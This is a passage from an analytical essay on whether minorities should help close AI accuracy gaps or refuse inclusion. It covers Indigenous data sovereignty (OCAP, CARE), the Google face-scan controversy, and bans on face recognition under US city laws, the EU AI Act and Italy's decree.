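In 2019, ten scholars who had met at a University of Michigan workshop turned these ideas into principles for data. In the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) pair each refusal with a commitment. For instance, they refuse to let anyone use data about people forever, and commit to retiring datasets that no longer serve the people they describe. The 32 points, which Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023) reprint with commentary in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, also include a refusal of always-on face recognition and a call for consent that is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. AI developers would find reversible consent particularly hard to honour once they had released a dataset or trained a model on it.

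Anna Lauren Hoffmann, one of the ten, has given the fullest account of how inclusion might weaken resistance. *Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) describes a pattern in how technology companies respond to criticism. A company admits that its product has harmed a group and offers a more inclusive version as the remedy. This makes the company that caused the harm the one best placed to repair it. The company earns good publicity, collects more detailed data and may keep regulators away. The discussion is then about how to improve the product, and hardly anyone asks whether the company should sell it at all.

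Hoffmann's example is the dating app Tinder, which offered more gender options after reports that other users were harassing transgender people. Hoffmann says the new settings could reduce harm to individuals but left transgender users to manage their own safety and did little about the hostility behind the harassment.

This argument is about how companies talk. Hoffmann calls her reading of mission statements, conferences and advertising campaigns selective, and it can't show how many activists gave up on a ban because a company had promised better data. Some events point the other way. In 2020, as Hoffmann notes, IBM announced that it intended to stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would no longer sell it to police. Researchers had criticised all three companies' face analysis software for bias. Work on bias did not prevent these withdrawals and may have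 helped cause them. The claim that inclusion takes effort away from resistance is plausible for a particular campaign with few people and little money, but unproven as a general rule.

### Predatory inclusion and the Google face scans

Inclusion can also harm people when its terms are unfair. Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls this "predatory inclusion" in *Race for Profit* (2019), a history of how banks and the property industry undermined Black homeownership in the United States. After decades of shutting Black buyers out, lenders gave them mortgages, but at higher cost and on worse terms than white buyers got. Access to credit was supposed to remedy the exclusion, but it became another way to profit from Black buyers.

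In *How do we want to be recognized?*, the anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara applies the term to face datasets, citing Taylor and a 2020 paper on machine learning datasets by Emily Denton and colleagues. Toft Djanegara uses it for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good. Developers who had neglected dark-skinned faces now wanted images of them, and some took photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. The comparison with mortgages is imperfect because a buyer with a bad mortgage suffers the loss personally, whereas somebody who gives up a face scan may never notice any harm. A better recogniser may instead harm other members of the group.

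Toft Djanegara's most troubling example is a Google project that became public in October 2019, when the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors had sought out Black people in several American cities and scanned their faces. According to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019), Google wanted a diverse sample so that its new phone would unlock for people of all skin tones. It hired the contractors through the staffing agency Randstad, and volunteers received $5 gift cards. One former worker said the team in Atlanta looked for homeless people because they were less likely to talk to the media. Several others said Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and say the phone was not recording.

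Google suspended the research, and Atlanta's city attorney wrote to demand an explanation. Google executives said they had told the contractors to be truthful, and the former worker said no Google manager was present when the team was ordered to focus on homeless people. The Atlanta broadcaster 11Alive reported that the company's investigation nevertheless found that the project had violated its policies. Google then said it would collect faces only on its own sites, according to Futurism's Robitzki.

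The worst details come from unnamed workers, but Google's own finding makes the general account credible. The planned product was a phone lock, one of the least harmful uses of face recognition, but the harm came from collecting the data. A supporter of equal accuracy could reply that honest explanations and decent pay would have solved the problem, and that without such scans the phone might have worked badly for Black customers. Refusers would point out that the performance gap made dark-skinned faces valuable to the company, and that contractors under pressure to collect scans quickly went to people for whom $5 was hard to turn down.

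### What refusal can achieve

Hassein, Hoffmann and the people Google's contractors approached could refuse different things. A person can refuse a system by leaving face unlock off or by campaigning against police cameras. A person can refuse to supply data by turning down the scan and the gift card. A programmer can refuse to improve a system, for example by declining to work on a police recogniser's errors. Nobody has to refuse all of these. A Black engineer might happily unlock a phone by face, and even contribute a scan to make that work better, but refuse to fix the same fault for a police force.

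Refusing to improve a system does not remove it, and most of the innocent people who suffer from its false positives had no part in the decision to refuse. Refusers reply that they want to take the software away from the police altogether, and that an accurate system would still serve unjust searches and arrests. Taking it away would have spared Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false match, but only if it had happened before his arrest. Until the refusers win, declining to improve the software leaves innocent people exposed to false matches, even though, as Samudzi observes, police also arrest the wrong people without it.

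People often cannot refuse to supply data because the state already has their photograph. Truthout reports that New York police loaded thousands of juvenile mugshots into a face recognition database, including some of children as young as 11, and that the FBI has used driving licence photographs of people with no criminal record. Few Americans can give up driving to avoid this. Cifor, Garcia and colleagues concede that not everyone can refuse safely, and they commit themselves to making "no" a real option in online services, but that would not help a child whose mugshot is already in a police database.

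People can still act together against a system that already has their faces. In 2021, four activists and two community organisations sued the face recognition company Clearview AI in California, according to Inquest's *From the Branding Iron to Digital Faceprints*. They alleged that its technology violated their privacy and enabled illegal surveillance that deterred people from protesting. Clearview had also been fined repeatedly in Europe and effectively forced out of Canada. This kind of refusal requires independent courts or regulators, which people under a hostile government may not have.

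Even where people are free to withhold their data, one person's refusal does not stop others from providing theirs. Rolf and colleagues' model of diminishing returns gives an estimate of the effect, with p again set at 1/2 and each refusal assumed to remove a proportionate share of the group's data. If 10% of the group refuse, the part of the group's error that depends on its own data grows by only about 5%. If 90% refuse, it roughly triples. A boycott therefore achieves very little until most people have joined it, and a developer can weaken it by paying the remaining few to provide more scans. The system will then also work better on the people who refused.

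Tuck and Yang argue that refusal should be collective because the harm is collective. That works best for a community with a recognised way of making decisions, and it raises the question of who may give or withhold consent for everybody else. Hassein and Samudzi can only try to persuade other Black people. Some will disagree, perhaps because they worry more about a false arrest than about a correct match.

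Finally, a group that refuses to be included can lose useful services. The Federation of American Scientists notes that modern facial recognition can be highly accurate when the user cooperates, as with a phone lock. A group that withholds images of its members' faces may get a version that works less well for them. The same choice arises with language, since software that serves speakers of a small language badly may also leave censors unable to read that language. The people who lose a service are often not the ones who gain protection from misuse.

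Refusers reply that communities can build useful technology on their own terms. In Sutherland and colleagues' chapter, Jas Rault describes Pollution Reporter, an app that a Toronto laboratory designed in 2019 under Indigenous leadership. It helps people in Ontario's Chemical Valley report pollution and connect it with health problems, without having to prove that they are ill. The app collects no data about its users, because it doesn't need to recognise anybody. But a face-recognition phone lock that works on dark skin usually needs dark-skinned faces to learn from, so a community that wanted one would have to supply the faces and then keep the police from getting either the data or the trained model.

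## The case for inclusion under a people's own authority

A community may want speech recognition or face unlock to work for its members and still fear what else its data could be used for. It might agree to supply the data if it could set the terms. Indigenous peoples have developed this position furthest. They call it Indigenous data sovereignty, their right to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) includes health records, census returns, environmental information and oral histories among these data, regardless of who collected them. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most of them.

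### Where the idea comes from

The main legal basis is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples of 2007, which reaffirms that Indigenous peoples may govern themselves and control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The Declaration has no article on data. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, finds that 13 of the Declaration's articles imply a right to data. It also applies the standard of free, prior and informed consent to data, which means a people must agree without pressure, before the work starts and knowing what it involves.

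First Nations in Canada had put similar ideas into practice before the Declaration. A royal commission reported in 1996 that nobody had consulted Aboriginal people about what information to collect, who should gather it or who should have access to it. Two years later, the committee steering a health survey of First Nations and Inuit drew up principles now known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, a community owns information about itself collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of a research project. Access means that a community can see data about itself wherever the data are held, and can decide who else may see them. Possession, which the committee added last, means that the community physically holds the data so that it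 can enforce its ownership.

The Havasupai case shows why possession matters. University researchers reused blood given for a diabetes study, and the Centre cites that study as a prominent example of the kind of research First Nations complain about.

OCAP is specific to First Nations, but the tribe could have asked for similar terms. If it had owned the samples collectively, the donors' signatures would not have been enough to release them for a new purpose. Control would have given the tribe a say in each new study before it began, and access would have let it find out what the university was doing with the blood. If the samples had been in a freezer that the tribe controlled, the researchers would have had to ask for them. Instead the tribe had to seek redress afterwards, and its settlement could not undo the studies already published. However, a tribe that reviews every new use will sometimes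 block research that would have helped patients.

Indigenous scholars and leaders later formed data sovereignty networks in other countries, including Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, Maiam nayri Wingara in Australia and the United States Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network. These networks want control of data, which collecting less of it does not by itself provide. Norway, for instance, does not break down its official statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, so it has no general statistics on the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Researchers have still collected information on ethnic background and language for particular studies, and according to the Expert Mechanism, the Sámi do not control it. The Sámi therefore lack figures that could show which services they need, and they also cannot decide who studies them. In 2024 the Saami Council adopted its own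 principles on owning and accessing data.

### FAIR and CARE

In 2018, Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Botswana to draft principles for use worldwide. They were responding in part to the FAIR principles, a widely used standard for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. To meet this standard, a collection of recorded speech would need a catalogue entry that search engines can find, a standard way to retrieve the files, common audio and transcript formats, and a description and licence clear enough for strangers to work with. FAIR allows an archive to keep recordings behind a login, but it does not specify who should control access. A collection could satisfy FAIR even if the speakers never knew they had been recorded. The features FAIR requires would also help someone build a tool to eavesdrop on them.

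The workshop compared FAIR and other mainstream standards with several Indigenous ones. Participants thought the mainstream standards dealt with the data themselves well enough, so they wrote principles about people and purpose instead. These are the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. This table condenses the wording of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019).

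| Principle | Main demand | Its three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples benefit from the data | Support for communities' own innovation and development; data that help them plan services and see what outsiders are doing; a fair share of any value |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples govern the data and decide how the data represent them | Collective and individual consent; access to the data a people needs to govern itself; the people's own rules for storing and sharing data |
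| Responsibility | Users of the data show openly how their work supports the people | Respectful relationships, as the people defines them; training and infrastructure; resources for data grounded in the people's languages and worldviews |
| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Harms and benefits judged from the people's perspective; action against imbalances of power; planning for future uses, with a record of the data's origin, purpose and limits |

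Carroll and colleagues want researchers to follow both the FAIR and CARE principles. An archivist can check much of FAIR by inspecting the files, but checking CARE requires talking to the people the data describe. Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* (2026) suggests that this may be why CARE is less well known, since building trust takes time that short research grants rarely allow.

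### An invented request for 500 hours of speech

In an invented example, a people of 20,000 has 6,000 remaining speakers of its language and a long dispute with the government over a planned mine. A foreign company asks for 500 hours of recorded speech. The company's speech recognition gets about half the words in the language wrong, and the company expects the recordings to bring that down to 15%. If each volunteer records two hours, the company needs 250 people, about 4% of the speakers. The system will also work better on the speech of the other 96%, whether or not they wanted it to.

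Collective benefit requires more than a lower error rate. Before agreeing, the people would need to know that the company will offer the improved service in their language, perhaps as captions for school lessons or a phone line at the clinic, at a price members can afford. They would also want to use the recordings in their own tools and in planning language teaching, and to receive a share of the income if the company sells the model to others. They could fairly refuse if the company mainly wanted to improve its products in larger languages.

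Authority to control requires the people's governing body to approve the project and each volunteer to agree to take part. The people would also keep a copy of everything, receive the error rates for each dialect and write the rules on who may use the recordings. The governing body could refuse if the company offered only a consent form in an app. In *EMRIP19* (2026), a July statement to the Expert Mechanism, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus declared that consent "cannot be reduced to simply clicking a box" and that decisions must follow customary law and be made collectively. The governing body would also have good reason to refuse if the company demanded a permanent licence transferable to any buyer.

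Responsibility would require the company to train and pay local transcribers and engineers, let speakers talk about their own lives instead of reading sentences translated from English, and publish reports on how it used the recordings. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, told a United Nations panel on AI in July 2026 that computer scientists and linguists lead many Indigenous language projects and that few fluent speakers shape the work. The people could insist on a larger role for fluent speakers and turn down a company that had rushed earlier volunteers through consent forms, as Google's contractors reportedly did.

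Ethics covers the risk of exposure. A system that gets 85% of words right could let the police search recorded phone calls for people organising protests against the mine. At the same panel, Faydah Dumarpa of the Philippine human rights commission said that AI surveillance had in some cases disproportionately affected Indigenous communities, particularly those defending their land. Before agreeing, the people would need a contract that bans such uses, a record of the ban that stays with the data, and an agreement on what happens if someone buys the company. They could refuse if the company already sold to the police or would not name its customers. They might also supply everyday conversation but keep ceremonial speech out of the collection.

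Carroll and colleagues say that data governance must address all four principles, so a generous payment cannot make up for missing consent.

The people can change a no into a yes later, but they cannot easily withdraw a yes once the company has trained a model. That is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear. But if most of the speakers are old, waiting also risks losing what they know. Arista recalled elders teaching that the greatest threat to their knowledge was forgetting, and said that the greatest threat now was distortion and the loss of community control. The people could avoid part of the dilemma by recording their elders now, keeping the recordings themselves and deciding about the company later.

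### Why either answer can be legitimate

Supporters of data sovereignty accept a people's decision to agree or refuse, provided that the people decided freely and understood the risks. A supporter of equal accuracy would probably see the 50% error rate as a fault to fix and a refusal as an obstacle, while someone who distrusts the police as much as Hassein does might see agreement as a mistake. The people could also agree to captions but refuse police transcription, or decide, as Simpson did with some of what she learned in Kahnawake, that outsiders should not have the information at all.

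A legitimate decision can still turn out badly. A people could follow every step, consent, and find ten years later that a new government has seized the model. Data sovereignty determines who may take that risk, but does not guarantee that they will judge it correctly.

In 2026, Indigenous representatives asked for both inclusion and the power to refuse. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway told the July panel that the Sámi needed a place in the national AI initiative so that new language models would reflect their lives, and warned that health tools built without representative data could give wrong assessments. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus demanded that companies stop using Indigenous knowledge and languages without collective consent, and asked for funding for technologies that communities control directly. The example UN speakers mention most often is Te Hiku Media,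 a Māori broadcaster that has built its own speech tools.

Arista asked more bluntly whether Indigenous peoples "or anyone else on the planet" had a right to refuse. In a September 2026 article for *UN Chronicle*, the United Nations magazine, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University call on institutions that use, develop or regulate AI to ask who has the power to say no. They also argue that some knowledge should never be digitized.

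Speakers can also get better AI in their language without having much authority over it. Vasily Nemechkin of Mordovia State University told the July panel that the Russian company Yandex offered 21 Indigenous languages, six of them with speech recognition and synthesis. Nemechkin named a national organisation and a federal agency as Yandex's partners, and described such projects as a priority of state language policy. A supporter of equal accuracy could welcome this as it stands, but a supporter of data sovereignty would also want to know whether each people had agreed, and on what terms.

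### Who may decide for a group

Any company that wants a people's consent has to find out who can give it. CARE refers to "Indigenous Peoples and governing bodies" but does not say which body decides when several claim the right to. Carroll and colleagues distinguish sovereign Indigenous nations from Indigenous health services, charities and businesses. The company in the example therefore could not rely on a friendly language charity's approval.

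Some peoples have several bodies with a good claim to authority. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a Sámi parliament, and some Sámi languages cross the borders. If a company needs approval from only one body, it can look for the most willing. If it needs approval from all of them, the most reluctant can hold up a service for everybody. If three bodies each had an independent 50% chance of saying yes, the company would succeed seven times in eight under the first rule and once in eight under the second. CARE does not specify which rule a people should adopt.

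Defenders of the model can reply that every government faces disputes about its mandate, and that states sign treaties on behalf of citizens who voted against them. Outsiders make the problem worse when they pick the representative they like best. Before anyone discusses recordings, a company could ask a people's institutions to agree on who decides. Arista also urged project leaders to check people's credentials and authority, so that identity does not replace knowledge. The defenders' reply is weaker where a colonial government has shaped the rules of membership, as Canada did in Kahnawake. A vote limited to registered members would once have excluded the women whom the Indian Act had stripped of their status.

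Members who disagree with a decision are in a difficult position whichever way it goes. Because CARE requires individual as well as collective consent, a speaker can keep her own voice out of the collection after her people says yes. But the company will still have 250 other voices, and its system will probably learn to transcribe her anyway. If the people says no, a member who cannot type and needs dictation software has to go without. This happens because a recorded voice is both personal information and part of a shared language. OCAP recognises individual and collective ownership, and the two can conflict.

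A people can soften these conflicts without removing them. It can put the decision to a vote of all its members, publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider. It could also commission a dictation tool that runs only on members' own devices. This would help the member who needs it without giving the company the recordings. The Expert Mechanism adds that Indigenous women face particular barriers and should participate fully in every stage, from producing data to publishing it. A company that hears only from a few male leaders cannot assume it has the people's consent.

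Both closing an accuracy gap and refusing to close it raise the question of who decides. A company that closes the gap without asking the people affected has decided for all of them, and so have activists who persuade the company to leave it open.

### Minorities without a recognised government

Many of the minorities with the most to fear from misuse have no institution that could sign an agreement. This is true even of some Indigenous peoples. The Expert Mechanism notes that states still deny their existence by leaving them out of censuses and development plans. Albert Barume, the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, argues that their land rights "do not originate from state authority or recognition", as the news site Grist reported in April 2026. Someone could argue the same about data rights, but a people would still need somebody able to exercise them.

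It is also unclear how far the model extends beyond Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration does not formally define them, and UN bodies rely heavily on how peoples identify themselves. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes CARE's emphasis on benefit, ethics and control as relevant to research with marginalised groups in general. But Carroll and colleagues base the authority to control on the inherent sovereignty of Indigenous nations, which most other minorities do not claim.

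Uyghurs in China cannot set up an independent body to refuse requests from their own government. Uyghur organisations abroad can speak freely, but they cannot safely consult people at home. Most Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, live as refugees. Those who depend on a host government and aid agencies for shelter and food may not feel free to refuse to give their fingerprints. Black Americans can organise openly, but no organisation has authority over all of them.

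A company could still follow three of the four principles with these groups by sharing the benefits, acting responsibly and looking for harms, even without a government to negotiate with. But nobody would hold the authority to control, so the group would depend on the company's goodwill. A union, church or cooperative could partly fill the gap by bargaining for its members. That might work for some Black Americans, though it would not stop other people from supplying their data. For Uyghurs in China, no version of the model looks workable now. Limits on what companies may sell to the Chinese government would not require the government to respect Uyghur consent.

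### Principles without legal force

Even a recognised people's principles may not bind anyone else. The UN Declaration is not a treaty, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre says that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. Arista told the July panel that neither Canada nor the United States has a central framework for regulating Indigenous data sovereignty. The existing standards are guidelines, and in Arista's experience people do not agree on what the term means.

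UN bodies have so far responded mostly with recommendations. In a 2025 study, the Expert Mechanism advised states to protect Indigenous data sovereignty through specific laws, and to treat CARE as a baseline where a people has no rules of its own. That October, a draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) only took note of the study. In April 2026, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, presented the Forum with another study, which recommended CARE and praised OCAP.

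Voluntary principles are also easy to dilute. In 2011 the First Nations Information Governance Centre found that researchers and others were misrepresenting OCAP, and it later registered the name as a trademark. Trademark law now protects the name, but no comparable law protects the data. In New Zealand, Māori experts designed a data governance model for the whole public service, but agencies have made only limited use of it.

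Supporters reply that principles become enforceable when they are written into a binding document. Dozens of First Nations communities have applied OCAP, and First Nations have passed privacy laws, set up research review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. In the invented example, the company needs 250 willing speakers and accurate transcripts, which gives it a reason to sign a contract that the people could later enforce in court. The Havasupai had to sue after the damage was done; an agreement on reuse would have made their position clearer from the start.

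The people's bargaining power depends on having something the company cannot get elsewhere. If decades of local radio are online, the company may be able to train on the broadcasts without asking. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus says such scraping of Indigenous languages is already happening. Where the company can do this, the people's refusal might delay the system or leave it less accurate, but would not prevent it. A government that already records the people's phone calls needs their consent even less.

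## The case for restricting uses instead of accuracy

A group that cannot keep its data from a government or company may still be able to limit by law how that data is used. Supporters of this approach think the main question is who may search for whom, and why, rather than how accurate the search is. Gizmodo's *Can We Make Non-Racist Face Recognition?* gives Ferguson, Missouri, as an example. The Justice Department found that police there routinely stopped Black drivers to raise money for the city, and issued arrest warrants over missed or partial payments. Black people made up 67% of the population but accounted for 85% of traffic stops. A camera that identified drivers with outstanding warrants could be right every time and still send officers mainly after people the city had treated unfairly.

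Joy Buolamwini, co-author of Gender Shades, did not think accuracy was enough either. In January 2019 she released a new audit, in which Amazon's system had an accuracy gap of 31 percentage points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. She wanted outsiders to keep auditing such systems. But in MIT Technology Review's *Making face recognition less biased doesn't make it less scary* (2019), she warned that without "algorithmic justice", accuracy and technical fairness "can create AI tools that are weaponized".

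People who agree with Buolamwini still disagree about how much the law should forbid. Some want to ban face recognition outright, at least for the police. Most governments and police forces prefer to allow it with safeguards.

### The argument for prohibition

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog call face recognition the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020), they point out that people cannot easily hide their faces, cameras can capture many faces from far away, and governments already hold photographs with names attached. The FBI could search about 640 million pictures but had only 145 million fingerprint records.

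Selinger and Hartzog agree that errors cause serious harm, especially to women and people of colour. But they think a 100% accurate system "might even be more dangerous", because people in power would want to use it more often. They quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 and held for almost 30 hours. Even if the technology became accurate, Williams said, "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database." He feared that police would come to their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

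This explains why someone might object to accurate face recognition, but a ban also needs an argument against milder rules. Hartzog and Selinger offered one in an earlier essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, which calls the technology "a menace disguised as a gift". They expect convenient uses, such as finding photos of one's children, to make people comfortable with face recognition until it is everywhere. Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that only prohibition can stop this process. This slippery slope argument may overstate how much convenient uses weaken opposition. Several American cities banned government use of face recognition when many of their residents were already unlocking phones with their faces.

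Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019). Stark thinks the basic problem is that these systems attach numbers to human faces at all, because racist science and administration have long relied on reducing people to features that officials can measure and rank. Stark therefore argues that face recognition would remain discriminatory even with "technical perfection", and would ban it for almost all purposes. A few narrow uses, such as a device that helps blind people, would be licensed, much as governments control plutonium but allow it in space probes.

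The claim about numbers is hard to accept in full, because a phone lock doesn't sort anybody by race. But Stark's case doesn't depend entirely on it. Stark also argues that the benefits are small because other methods of confirming identity work just as well, and compares using face recognition for this to heating homes with plutonium. But plutonium is scarce and difficult to make, while anyone with a face recognition program can copy it, so a licensing system would be much harder to enforce for face recognition than for plutonium.

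Malkia Devich-Cyril, an activist whose mother lived under FBI surveillance as a civil rights campaigner, sees the police as the main problem. *Defund Facial Recognition* (Devich-Cyril, 2020) rejects both oversight and technical improvements, and argues that face recognition "must go" along with American policing as we know it. Its most practical proposal is to cut off funding, including federal grants for police equipment. In Detroit, protesters in about 40 cars drove around the homes of city council members to demand that they vote against a $219,000 extension of a face recognition contract.

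### The argument for permission with safeguards

The case for allowing police some use of face recognition is that a total ban would prevent searches almost everyone would support, such as looking for a kidnapped child. In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, the legal scholar Asress Gikay argues against a complete ban on live face recognition by police. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2018 for the US government to regulate the technology, and compared it with cars, food and medicines, which are also useful and dangerous.

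A rule that two officers must check every match reduces mistakes, but it does not protect an activist whom the system has correctly identified. That person needs a rule about who may be on the watchlist. A law with many safeguards against mistakes can look strict and still leave the police free to search for anyone they like.

Brian Brackeen, who ran the face recognition company Kairos, thought permission gave the police too much power in any case. He told Gizmodo that an officer might identify 30 images an hour unaided, but no police department would limit its software to that rate. Kairos turned down a contract with the body camera maker Axon, and Brackeen called on every face recognition company to stop selling to the police. Devich-Cyril distrusts regulation for another reason, saying that a Microsoft employee wrote a Washington State law that does almost nothing to limit government use,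 and that technology companies want federal rules that would give them a stable market.

### Bans in American cities

By August 2020, 13 cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government agencies from using face recognition, according to Selinger and Hartzog. The cities included San Francisco, Oakland and Boston. These bans apply however accurate the software is, so they would stop a city's police from misusing a system that works perfectly on everyone. They would also stop the police from using that system to find a kidnapped child.

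City bans cannot restrict the federal government. Devich-Cyril reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has searched millions of driving licence photographs in Maryland without a warrant, although the state grants special licences to undocumented immigrants. A ban in Baltimore would not have prevented this. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2020 would have banned federal agencies from using face recognition and withheld some funding from states and cities that did not adopt similar bans.

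California, Oregon and New Hampshire restricted face recognition only in police body cameras. California's restriction took effect in January 2020 and was set to expire after three years.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more people than any city ban. Its bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk systems were supposed to follow, but a 2026 amendment postponed those for biometric systems to December 2027.

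One ban covers systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other things. It applies to both selling and using such systems, whether or not their inferences are correct. For instance, a shop could not lawfully install a camera that identifies Roma customers, even if the camera never made a mistake.

However, the text of the ban, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The labelling exception lets developers measure performance gaps. The police exception is more worrying because its scope is unclear. *Recital 30*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives the harmless examples of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but a police force that wanted to sort people by ethnicity might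 read the exception more broadly.

Another ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places in most cases. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban, but national governments pushed for police exceptions, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported during the negotiations. The final law allows police to use the technology to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

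The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions for using these exceptions. A country must first pass a law that allows them. The police must assess how the search will affect people's rights, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start before requesting approval, but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which should help people like Robert Dillon, the Florida man arrested after a false match.

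The limits on purpose also protect people whom the system correctly identifies. Police could not lawfully run a live search for 100 peaceful activists, however accurately the system recognized their faces. But national law defines the crimes that can justify a search, and a government with a broad definition of terrorism might try to apply it to some of the activists.

This ban does not cover police who wait until after a protest to search the recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) discusses this distinction, and its subtitle raises the question of whether the ban is "much ado about nothing". The ban does matter, because a live search lets officers stop somebody on the spot, but it does little for an activist who fears a police visit a week later. Later searches count as high-risk, as does live identification by private companies.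 The high-risk rules require registration and human oversight, which can catch errors and make misuse more visible, but they do not forbid an accurate search for people who should not be targeted.

The Act also bans AI tools that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban, too, applies to accurate and biased systems alike. But under the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it does not cover voice recordings or face collections that developers use only to train or test models without identifying anyone. A company could therefore collect pictures of a minority group's faces from the internet to close a performance gap without breaking the ban, though data protection law might still stop it.

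### What happened in Italy

Italy has tested how well these limits hold. In July 2026 the EU warned that the government's draft decree on face recognition broke the AI Act, Magenta reported in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The government approved a revised version on August 4, with changes that restricted the use of data from public places and strengthened judicial control, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

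The decree allows live identification only to prevent a specific, serious threat or to find missing people and victims of certain crimes. The deputy justice minister said the police would have to build a separate database for each purpose and delete it when the authorisation expired. But a prosecutor, rather than a judge, authorises the search. That is controversial because prosecutors represent one side in a criminal case, and judges grant this kind of permission in other areas of Italian criminal procedure.

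Italy had switched on live face recognition by October 1, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026). Both sides can use this case. The government narrowed its plans after the EU's warning, which suggests that the Act had some force. Yet the government presented the decree as bringing Italian law into line with the Act, so a law that bans live face recognition in principle also gave Italy a template for introducing it.

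### How well a rule has to work

A rule about how a model is used can forbid a harmful search, such as one for an activist, and still allow a helpful one, such as one for a murderer. The errors caused by a performance gap hide both people. The rule may fail, but it doesn't have to be very reliable to protect people better than those errors do.

In the invented example, the old camera system found 70 of the 100 activists on the watchlist and the improved one found 95. Suppose the law forbids the police to search for peaceful activists, and the chance that they obey is q. The improved system then finds 95 × (1 − q) activists on average, which is fewer than 70 if q is above about 26%. Even a rule that the police usually broke could protect the activists better than the old errors did, and bystanders would still benefit from fewer false alarms. Combining the rule with the old system would protect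 the activists most, but the old system's false alarms would harm innocent people when the police made lawful searches.

If the government would never obey the rule, q is zero and the old errors keep 25 activists from being found, at least until they walk past more cameras. The most serious problem for the position is that a government that wants to persecute a minority can ignore the law, change it or never pass it. European law does not bind police in China. The ban on live identification also restricts only police use, and WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that it does not stop companies from selling such systems.

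Governments that accept limits often exempt the places where minorities are most at risk. The AI Act does not treat border control areas as public places, so its ban on live identification does not apply there. ARTICLE 19 (2024) reports that civil society groups have called for bans on biometric identification that include borders, because the harms often fall on marginalised groups.

A capability can also outlast the legal limits on its use. Il Post reports that Italy's existing security cameras may now get face recognition software, which police may switch on only after a crime and only to identify people already under suspicion. Once the software is installed, a future government could allow more searches without adding any new technology.

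Defenders of use rules reply that performance gaps don't last either. A vendor can close one with a software update, and the people this exposes may never find out. Repealing a law usually takes a public decision that opponents can fight. Laws can also become stricter. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide for campaigners, points out that EU countries can turn the partial ban on live identification into a full one at any time, and could apply it to private companies too.

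Supporters of prohibition would also address the problem of dormant software by keeping the police from buying it. A government that wanted to start searching for activists would then have to find the money, choose a vendor and install the system. That would give opponents time to organise, but it would only delay a determined government that faced no independent courts or elections. Defenders of use rules can try to restrict what foreign companies sell to such a government, although this achieves little if the government has capable suppliers at home.

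## Whether better language models for minorities lead to surveillance

Restrictions on foreign sales do little to stop a government that can build its own surveillance tools, but AI that performs worse for the group being monitored might still slow it down. Poor language models could cause such a delay, because nobody can search a population's conversations without understanding them. China and Israel both wanted to monitor people whose languages AI handled badly, and both paid to improve AI in those languages.

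### How a language gap hinders a censor

Human censors could not read everything that China's roughly one billion internet users posted, so Chinese platforms turned to AI. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law, describes a system in which software scans everything first and people judge the doubtful cases. Law gives an example from September 2025, when microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about the conversation, but it never arrived.

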